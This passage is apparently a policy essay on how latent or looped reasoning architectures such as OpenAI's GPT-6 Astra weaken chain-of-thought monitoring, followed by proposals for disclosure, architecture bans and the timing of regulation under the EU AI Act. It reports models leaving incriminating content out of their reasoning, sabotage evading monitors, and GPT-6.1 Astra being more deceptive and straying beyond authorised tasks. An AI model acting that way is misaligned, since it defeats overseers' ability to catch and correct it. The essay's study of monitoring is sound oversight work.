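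OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's calculations was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim (2026) points out in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Pachocki did not deny the looping. His reply implied that OpenAI had used it sparingly. Raschka, whose architecture surveys appear earlier, wrote that reusing layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger ordinary model would also need to write less.

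A 32-layer model looped twice does have about the same depth as a 64-layer model, but whether a factor of two is small is harder to say. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* mentions an estimate from open-weight models that 1.3 times as many layers double the length of the tasks a model can do without written reasoning. If that estimate is taken literally, twice as many layers would allow tasks about six times as long, because task length would double $\log 2 / \log 1.3 \approx 2.6$ times. The post warns that the estimate is shaky and that repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one.

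OpenAI released the model two days after the first report. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI had not seen it hide messages in innocent-looking text. The company also said that Astra was better aligned, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on the model's written reasoning, some of the decrease could have come from reasoning that revealed less.

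It is unclear how much of the change came from the architecture, which OpenAI has not fully confirmed. Redwood Research thinks that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three other reasons why chain-of-thought monitoring is getting less reliable:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, and this can influence the reasoning too.
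- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they write nothing down.

Pachocki has an obvious interest in directing attention away from the architecture, but other companies have reported related problems. Davies and Bearman note that Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though its reasoning was still legible, and that Anthropic found a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1's control over its chain of thought. A promise to avoid latent reasoning would therefore only partly protect monitorability.

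Several researchers were less worried about Astra itself than about what would follow it. A developer might train a model with few loops and increase the number later with little or no further training, which is impossible with an ordinary stack of layers. Competitors might also copy the technique and go further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications.

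Published research gives some reason to doubt that the number of loops will get very high. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports, from a summary compiled by an AI model, that an early looped model with 3.5 billion weights ran up to 64 loops, a later one called Ouro used four, and Loopie, the largest so far at 20 billion weights, used two. More loops may not be worth the computation in bigger models. But these models are all small compared with frontier models, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how its version behaves.

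The choice seems open for now. Davies and Bearman found no frontier model confirmed to use an architecture that reasons without text, and Astra still writes a chain of thought. If latent reasoning became standard, companies would write kernels and serving software for it and build training environments around it, and customers would get used to the lower prices.

### What developers promise and what they disclose

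Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider monitorability when choosing an architecture, and to explain in the system card any decision to use a less monitorable one. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the paper. OpenAI still calls preserving monitorability a core goal. It has also tried to keep to a rule against training models on the content of their reasoning, since a model rewarded for innocent-looking thoughts might learn to hide the others. When it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly so that nobody would have a reason to make it presentable.

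These are serious efforts, but a core goal is not a limit. OpenAI measured a decline, published it and released the model anyway.

Davies and Bearman wanted outsiders to be able to follow such declines. They collected 21 possible indicators, scored them for usefulness and practicality, and chose one for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. They then graded the three leading developers on what each had disclosed by mid-October 2026, and all three received the same grades.

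| Indicator | What it would tell an outsider | Disclosure by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to raw reasoning and architecture details | Whether the model still needs written reasoning for hard tasks | Partial |
| Naturalness | Whether people can read the reasoning | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer | Partial |
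| Detection | How much harmful behaviour the monitor misses | Partial |
| Uplift | How much the reasoning helps, compared with watching actions alone | Full |

The companies differ in some ways despite their identical grades. Google DeepMind, for example, reports legibility on the scale that Davies and Bearman recommend but does not regularly report faithfulness. Each company also uses its own tests, so an outsider can't tell whose models are easiest to monitor. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that scoring the indicators was partly a matter of judgement.

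Access to architecture details matters most for catching a change early, since the other four indicators require a finished model. Companies have some reason to be reluctant to share these details, because competitors would want them. Anthropic said in October that it would "generally seek" to share them with outside evaluators when they are highly relevant to a risk, but warned about leaks.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) offers a way around this. Companies would regularly publish the approximate opaque serial depth of their most capable models, perhaps as a multiple of the depth of a well-known open model. A statement like "three times as deep as Gemma 3 27B" would give competitors very little to copy. An independent evaluator could check it by interviewing employees, without seeing the design. Employees would also have a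 way to report false statements.

The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released products, provided they were at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood Research would include prototypes because a company can abandon an architecture more easily early in its development, and the same reason applies to hardening generally. Companies would also publish a policy on which architectures they consider risky, how they weigh performance against monitorability, and roughly what share of their researchers and computing power goes into such designs. That share could give the earliest warning, because companies spend on research before they have a product.

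Depth would miss some things, such as agents communicating in a form nobody can read by sharing parts of their internal states. This could add little to the total depth, so Redwood Research asks companies to disclose separately how their agents communicate. Disclosure also doesn't oblige companies to stop letting monitorability decline. Davies and Bearman hoped that bad publicity would discourage them from doing so, but concede that the release of Astra suggests publicity may not be enough.

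### Judge the results, or commit to an architecture

If disclosure is too weak, companies could agree on a limit. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, started a discussion about what the limit should apply to with the 2026 post *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. Hubinger argues that latent reasoning is bad only to the extent that it helps models hide sabotage. He therefore proposes that companies agree to use a model internally only if tests show it cannot carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. The monitor could use the chain of thought, tools for interpreting the model's internal numbers, or anything else the company uses in practice.

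This is appealing because it doesn't require people to agree about architecture. Someone who thinks researchers will learn to read internal states can try to prove it. If a model fails, the company can improve its monitoring or undo whatever made the model hard to monitor.

One reply called the proposal reasonable and better than no commitment, but said it would start the argument at the worst time, when many people have worked hard on the model and want to release it. The test results will be open to interpretation, especially about whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. Going back to the old architecture means paying for another training run, so the company will be tempted to do a little fine-tuning and declare the problem fixed. The reply added that tests cover only the behaviours somebody thought to test for, whereas a readable chain of thought can reveal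 unexpected ones. It suggested adding a commitment not to train latent-reasoning models at all.

The argument for judging by results was that it is easier to get a promising new technique removed from the next training run when there is clear evidence against it than when the worry is only theoretical. This seems true of most organisations.

But the evidence may come late. The critic of the proposal imagined an architecture that makes little difference at first but causes models' ability to reason without writing down the steps to improve faster. Suppose this ability doubles with each generation of standard models and grows 2.4-fold with the new design, and tests can reliably detect only differences of 50% or more. The new design would be ahead by 20% after one generation, 44% after two and 73% after three. Tests could not reliably detect its lead until the third generation, when, in the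 critic's words, "you might be too locked into the architecture for this battle to be winnable".

The disagreement thus depends largely on whether evidence accumulates faster than kernels, software and expectations do. The numbers in the example are invented, and a jump to a thousand steps of latent reasoning would probably be noticeable in the first model that used it. Gradual increases in looping are more worrying because each one looks small compared with the last.

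Commenters also disagreed about whether a ban on an architecture could be precise enough to enforce. One thought "neuralese" was too vague for binding rules. Another replied in effect that designs with unlimited depth have an exact mathematical definition, and gave them about a 25% chance of becoming a problem. Looped models fall in between, so someone would have to choose a limit. The researcher Fabien Roger once suggested 100,000 serial operations as the point where a model no longer relies mainly on text. By the same count, GPT-3 uses about 400, so it could loop 250 times and still pass, which Irving considers far too lenient. A much lower ceiling could allow a few loops and still exclude long latent reasoning. If Pachocki's figure for Astra is typical, such a ceiling would restrict companies little today. It would become a burden later if a deeper design turned out to be both cheaper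 and safe, and companies would then need an agreed way to raise the ceiling.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI soon provided a counterexample to the claim that a trained model is hard to stop. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the plan. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI dropped the release despite the work already put into the model and the money it could have made.

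So the critic's claim is too strong as a general rule, because a company can stop a finished model when its own tests show clear misbehaviour. OpenAI had less to lose by stopping because it was already selling GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* records that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

The case is much weaker evidence about whether a company would change an architecture. OpenAI gave up only one release. Neither Jain's explanation nor the Journal's report blamed the model's architecture, and it is not publicly known whether GPT-6.2 Astra has a different one. The decision was also about releasing a model to customers, while Hubinger's rule would apply to models that a company uses internally. And deception in a test is a more obvious reason to stop than reasoning that has become somewhat less informative. OpenAI had evidence of such a decline in GPT-6 Astra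 a few weeks earlier, and released the model with extra monitoring.

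## When to impose safety requirements

OpenAI found its evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra while it could still drop the release. Once a whole industry has built on a design, evidence of a danger may arrive when the design is too difficult to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While people can still control a technology, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

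Collingridge considered error unavoidable, so he wanted people to prefer decisions they can correct rather than rely on predicting harms better. A decision is correctable if a mistake comes to light quickly and costs little to fix. He also advised keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies that still perform tolerably after a mistaken decision. If nobody can estimate in advance the cost of applying a remedy, which he called the "control cost", he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they turn out badly.

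David Collingridge's signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power and the US space shuttle. Pretraining a leading AI model has all four signs, whereas an output filter has none.

Collingridge also noticed that forecasts can entrench a technology, through what he called the hedging circle. Energy planners expect demand to grow and build large power stations just in case. Consumers then get used to plentiful electricity, and demand grows as forecast. Something similar could happen with AI chips, because designers who expect the transformer to dominate build chips that make it cheaper to run, which helps it dominate.

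Genus and Stirling admire Collingridge's work but find gaps in it. He wanted the people whom a technology affects to have a say, but he did not explain how to identify them or how they could prevail against powerful interests. His preference for small steps also fits badly with problems such as climate change, which seem to need large and rapid changes. Genus and Stirling answer that small steps can add up to a radical change, but concede that the tension remains. AI raises a further difficulty, because trial and error is a good method only if people can survive the errors, and some harms that worry AI researchers, such as an engineered pandemic, would be very hard to recover from.

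### The argument for early requirements

The argument that safety requirements must come before hardening has four premises:

1. Some design choices in AI harden.
2. Once they have hardened, safety retrofits cost more or achieve less.
3. Some of the choices that harden matter for safety.
4. People can know what to require before it is too late.

It is hard to deny that some AI design choices have become entrenched. No leading developer has replaced gradient-based training, and competing companies share a request format. There are still sound reasons to doubt that a particular component is entrenched. Developers often change their designs. Moonshot and MiniMax, for example, both rebuilt attention when they expected to save enough computation. Liebowitz and Margolis would add that a design may last simply because it is good.

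Safety retrofits can work even on entrenched systems. Android's engineers made an old system much safer by changing only the new code, and Tice and colleagues' stories about well-behaved AI worked nearly as well when they were added late in training. Both retrofits worked because nobody had to replace the entrenched part. Retrofits are harder when many parties must act together, as with a new message format, or when a model's weights have already been published. Each claim that a component is too entrenched to retrofit therefore needs its own evidence.

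Some design choices that are hard to change also make AI less safe, but few such cases are known, so a sceptic could still doubt that safety requirements are urgent. Language models take in instructions and data as a single stream, which is a known weakness. Dangerous knowledge in published weights is a second case, and unreadable reasoning could become a third. It is unclear how many more exist. Nobody has shown that backpropagation makes AI less safe than another way of learning would. Much of today's safety work also happens in post-training, filters and tool permissions, which developers can change within weeks or months. For prompt injection, systems like CaMeL can limit the damage without changing the model.

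The last premise is the most doubtful, since it contradicts one half of Collingridge's dilemma. The designers of GPT-2 could hardly have foreseen hidden instructions in job applications. Even regulators who understand a danger can choose a poor remedy, as with the double-hull tankers that had undivided tanks. Sam and colleagues found that starting safety training somewhat after the first token was safer on several tests, but a rule requiring developers to start with the first token would have sounded prudent in 2025, before that finding.

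Still, people can avoid some mistakes without a detailed forecast. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge thought knowledge about similar decisions could help people avoid big mistakes with a new technology. Investigators in many fields have needed records of what happened before an accident, so we can expect them to want to read an AI system's reasoning, even without knowing what the accident will be. This is a stronger argument for requiring that systems remain inspectable in some way than for requiring any particular architecture.

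Regulators also need the means to impose the requirements they choose. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, observes that controlling a risk also takes technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A regulator could judge a design correctly and in time but lack the power to act.

### What it costs to wait

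Even someone who accepts all four premises might prefer to wait, because a rule costs something and the danger may turn out not to exist. Suppose a rule costs 10 now, in millions of dollars or any other unit, and there is a 30% chance that it proves necessary. A government that waits pays nothing if the danger is imaginary. If the danger is real, it pays $R$ for a retrofit. Waiting is cheaper on average when

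$$0.3R < 10, \quad \text{that is, when } R < 33.$$

The retrofit can therefore cost three times as much as the early rule, and waiting is still the better choice.

The early rule might also fix the wrong design. If this is as likely as not, then half the time the danger is real, the government pays for the rule and needs the retrofit as well. The early rule now costs $10 + 0.3 \times 0.5 \times R$ on average, while waiting costs $0.3R$. The two are equal when

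$$R = \frac{10}{0.3 \times 0.5} \approx 67.$$

A mistaken rule can do further damage if companies build on the design it prescribes. If this adds 20 to the cost of the later retrofit, the threshold rises to about 87.

So far the calculation leaves out the harm that people suffer while the government waits. If the danger is real, let this harm be $H$, and suppose that an early rule prevents it if the rule fixes the right design. Ignoring the extra damage from a mistaken rule, an early rule that costs $c$ is then cheaper when

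$$c < p\,q\,(R + H),$$

where $p$ is the chance that the rule proves necessary and $q$ is the chance that it fixes the right design. With $H = 20$, the threshold for the retrofit falls from 67 to 47. If $H$ is 67 or more, the early rule is better even if the retrofit is free. Harm that continues because the retrofit only partly works belongs in $H$ too.

This makes the argument for early rules strongest where the harm could be catastrophic, but also easy to abuse. If $H$ is large enough, a tiny $p$ will justify almost any rule, including rules that contradict each other. The estimates of $p$ and $q$ need independent support, such as an experiment or a similar case from another industry.

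Collingridge's own remedy can be added as a third option. Suppose that a retrofit would cost 100, but that spending 3 now on keeping the design changeable would reduce this to 40. With the same chances as before, the average costs are:

| Policy | No harm while waiting | Harm of 100 while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 30 | 60 |
| Impose a rule that has a 50% chance of fixing the right design | 25 | 40 |
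| Keep the design changeable | 15 | 45 |

If the design causes no harm in the meantime, keeping it changeable is clearly the best policy, at $3 + 0.3 \times 40 = 15$. When the harm is large, the early rule does better, because a cheap correction doesn't help people who have already been hurt. Regulators can also combine the two policies, for example by requiring companies to keep an older interface working while they introduce a safer one.

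The model overstates the benefit of waiting because it assumes that a government that waits will find out whether the danger is real. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that a danger may exist long before there is evidence of it. The model also adds everyone's costs together. In practice, AI companies would pay for most rules, while much of the harm would fall on other people, so the two groups will disagree about when to act even if they agree on every number in the model.

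### The latest date to begin

Retrofits become more expensive as a design hardens. Suppose one would cost 20 today and the cost doubles every year. It reaches 67, the threshold for a rule with a 50% chance of being right, after

$$\log_2 \frac{67}{20} \approx 1.74 \text{ years},$$

or about 21 months. Including a harm of 20 lowers the threshold to 47 and brings the date forward to about 15 months. A rule has to be in force by then, so the latest date to begin is earlier by the time it takes to write and enforce it.

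This length of time has varied widely in the European Union. A set of amendments to the EU's AI Act took eight months to go from the European Commission's proposal in November 2025 to publication in July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an article by the law firm Cuatrecasas. But the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems will not apply until December 2027, 40 months after the Act entered into force in August 2024.

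In the example without harm, a government that needs eight months can collect evidence for another 13 months before it starts, while one that needs 40 months should have started 19 months ago. The doubling time is invented, and a longer one would leave more time, but a slow government would still have to decide with less evidence than a fast one.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, a wise tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. He adds that AI took only four years to go from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading companies.

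### What a rule can demand

A government can influence an AI design before it becomes entrenched without specifying what the design should be. Policies for doing this differ in how much lawmakers must know in advance, and the more they must know, the more likely they are to make mistakes.

A design standard prescribes how to build something. The double-hull requirement was one, and a limit on opaque serial depth would be another. An inspector can check compliance from the plans, before a company has spent money on training. But lawmakers have to know which design is safe, and if they are wrong, the law helps entrench the mistake.

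A performance standard prescribes a result instead. One of the 2026 amendments to the AI Act comes close to this. It bans AI systems intended to produce sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. It also bans other systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mentions cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output, among other possible measures. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A provider could therefore comply with built-in safety, a retrofit or both, and could change its architecture without the law having to be rewritten.

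If describing the result instead of the design raised the chance of a suitable rule from 50% to 80%, the threshold in the waiting model would fall from 67 to about 42. But somebody has to test the result, usually on a nearly finished system, after the developer has chosen the architecture and paid for pretraining. Announcing the standard early reduces this problem, because developers are less likely to choose an architecture they expect to fail the test.

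Disclosure rules require companies only to provide information. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California passed its law in 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that how the state implements it will affect AI governance around the world. Disclosure is a good way to improve the estimates of $p$ and $q$, and it doesn't require lawmakers to know in advance which design is best. But timing matters, because an incident report comes after something has gone wrong, whereas a company could report the opaque depth of a planned model before training it. Disclosure also leaves companies free to continue with a design that is known to be risky.

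Lawmakers can also write a rule in advance that takes effect only when a particular sign appears, which removes most of the drafting time from the calculation above. Existing and proposed triggers mostly concern a model's size, as with the AI Act's computing threshold for stricter rules, or the harm it could do. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill that sets the threshold for blocking a model at more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Neither trigger would respond to a design that is becoming entrenched before anyone knows what harm it can do. A rule aimed at entrenchment might require developers to give outside evaluators access to the architecture once half of the leading models use latent reasoning. Half may be too late, so lawmakers would probably want a lower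 figure.

One difficulty with triggers is that companies want to know when a rule will apply. The Commission proposed that requirements for high-risk systems apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that technical standards and other compliance tools were ready. Cuatrecasas reports that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both rejected this and insisted on fixed dates. Choosing the threshold for a trigger is also difficult. In the 1930s, one leading expert's findings determined an official limit for safe lead exposure, and the limit was wrong. Genus and Stirling give this as an example of what happens when a few experts dominate a field. That could easily happen with AI, because much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies.

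Finally, governments can pay for alternatives. For example, they could fund a full-scale test of a model with separate channels for instructions and data. This would show whether the design has hidden weaknesses, a concern MiniMax had about its own new architecture. Arthur's model suggests that this money is most useful early. Genus and Stirling take Collingridge's approach to mean that governments should preserve a range of alternatives and avoid lavish support for one favourite. At current prices, a range of frontier models would be extremely expensive, so most of the tests would have to be smaller.

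| Instrument | What it demands before hardening | What lawmakers must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design standard | A particular way of building the system | Which design is safe | Can entrench a mistake |
| Performance standard | A result, reached by any method | Which harm to prevent and how to test for it | The test may come after the main choices |
| Disclosure | Information about plans, tests and incidents | Which questions to ask | Nobody has to change anything |
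| Triggered rule | Nothing until the sign appears | Which sign comes early enough | Uncertain start; the threshold may be wrong |
| Funding for alternatives | Public money, and nothing from other developers | Which alternatives are worth testing | Companies may not adopt the result |

### Systems already on the market under the EU AI Act

Any requirement that arrives after the first products do must also settle what happens to those products. Grandfathering exempts them from a new rule, for a time or for good, and the AI Act does both. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the current text after the amendments of July 2026. Together with the new dates for high-risk systems, it gives the following scheme:

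| Already on the market | Before | Has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video (duty to mark the output as artificial) | 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in employment or education | 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Only after a significant change in design |
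| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same two dates | By 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant change |
| Parts of certain large public IT systems set up under EU law | 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

These exemptions do not allow anyone to continue with practices that the Act bans outright.

The deadline for general-purpose models is the most relevant to AI developers, and it will probably burden them little. Companies replace their models within months, so few models from before August 2025 will still have many users two years later. Models with published weights are the exception. Their developers can supply missing documents by the deadline but cannot correct the copies that other people have downloaded.

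High-risk systems get a much more generous exemption. The requirements for stand-alone systems were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union says compliance became harder than expected partly because technical standards were prepared late, and the amendments postponed the date by 16 months. Every system that reaches the market during those months can qualify for the exemption. Cuatrecasas explains that once a provider has lawfully placed just one unit of a given type and model on the market before the new date, it can keep selling more units without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same.

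This exemption gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline and not to redesign the product afterwards. A provider that discovers a safer architecture in 2029 would lose the exemption by adopting it and would have to put the new version through the full assessment, which would add to the cost of the retrofit. Minor repairs would not trigger the assessment, because only significant changes end the exemption.

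American law treated old tankers more strictly, setting a date by which every single-hull ship had to leave the trade. Most privately used high-risk AI systems have no such deadline, and they may not need one if products change as quickly as the models inside them. A recruitment tool that runs on another company's model will have to switch models when the old one is withdrawn. If this switch counts as a significant change in design, the exemption will usually be short. Otherwise, a product could keep its exemption while almost everything that determines its behaviour changes.

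### Slowing down, preparing, or becoming more resilient

Amodei wants more time to discover and correct dangers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation in November but called a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

Stanton (2026) describes the outline's five elements in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block any release, internal use or training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. A speed limit would prevent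 AI from improving itself without human involvement, and the law would also moderate how quickly capabilities advance across the industry.

The speed limit might be a waiting period before a much more capable model could help improve its successors. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model. It has also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve weight security and the model's alignment.

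The risk assessment at the start of training and the power to block a training run could both influence a design before it becomes entrenched. None of the proposals prescribes an architecture, so there is little danger of locking in the wrong one. The waiting period is less useful because it would restrict how a company uses its new model in research, but customers could still buy the model and build on it, so interfaces would become more entrenched during the wait. Slowing the whole industry would help only if research on risks continued at its former speed while companies made fewer commitments to new designs.

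Safety requirements may also be slow to become law in the United States. Stanton reports that Democrats, who will control both houses of Congress from January, intend to make AI regulation a priority, but he quotes a Columbia University professor who expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Amodei does not think voluntary action can replace legislation, because a single company that refuses to cooperate could put the public at risk.

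In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare to regulate before they decide what to require. They assume that AI could transform society within about ten years and will probably do more good than harm, but that nobody knows which rules will be best. They also assume that capable institutions take a long time to build. They therefore want governments to start now on reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, testing of models before deployment, information-sharing with allies, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly.

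An article in Lawfare gives a reason for that last measure: many state and federal bills treat AI as a static technology, and their definitions may not cover future models.

In the waiting model, this preparation shortens the time between deciding on a rule and enforcing it. It could cut that time from 40 months to eight, which would let a government wait for better evidence without missing the deadline. Winter and Bullock say that their measures would impose negligible burdens on AI companies and that taxpayers would bear the cost. This is plausible for whistleblower protection but much less so for mandatory testing. The more serious limitation is that preparation doesn't stop a design from becoming entrenched. A well-staffed regulator that insists on strong evidence could still watch companies adopt latent reasoning and conclude two years later that they should not have. The measures would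 therefore work better with a trigger that obliges the regulator to decide.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put less weight on controlling the models. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want model alignment to be only one of many defences, of which the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

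Resilience reduces $H$, and its great advantage is that it doesn't depend on a forecast about architectures. A hospital that can keep working after a cyberattack has some protection whether the attacker used a transformer or another architecture. Kapoor and colleagues also want to reform institutions as well as defend them. For example, they ask whether drug testing could become faster so that patients benefit sooner from AI's discoveries. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal.

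If organisations change slowly, as Kapoor and colleagues believe, society may have longer than AI companies suggest before it depends on a particular design. But inside those companies, kernels, training environments and chip orders can entrench an architecture long before most hospitals or schools use it. Resilience would also take time to build, because hospitals and power companies would be slow to strengthen their defences. That work therefore has to start early, as does work on a law that will take a long time to put in place.

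### Whether early rules protect the leading companies

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI. The charge is that leading companies support regulation because it keeps competitors out. Regulation can have this effect in principle. If complying with a rule costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.05% of it, while a company with $10 million pays half. A newcomer with a safer design might then never reach the market.

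Amodei has tried to answer this. According to the article in Lawfare, he repeatedly stresses that regulation should place fewer hurdles in front of smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. Such an exemption protects most start-ups, but not the few trying to catch up with the leaders, which are the most likely to produce a rival design at full scale. However, a company's interest in a rule is not evidence that the rule is bad. Anthropic would also have to obey the rule, and a law that let the government block training runs could cost it a great deal.

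Rules can protect an existing design, as American nuclear rules did for light water reactors. The evidence is less clear that Amodei's proposals would protect a company. Performance standards reduce the risk of favoring an existing design because a newcomer can meet them with a different one, though it still has to pay for the tests.

Exemptions can favour established companies as well. A company that sells one unit of a high-risk system before the December 2027 deadline can keep selling that design in Europe without meeting the AI Act's new requirements. A competitor that enters the market with a safer product a month after the deadline will have to meet all of them.
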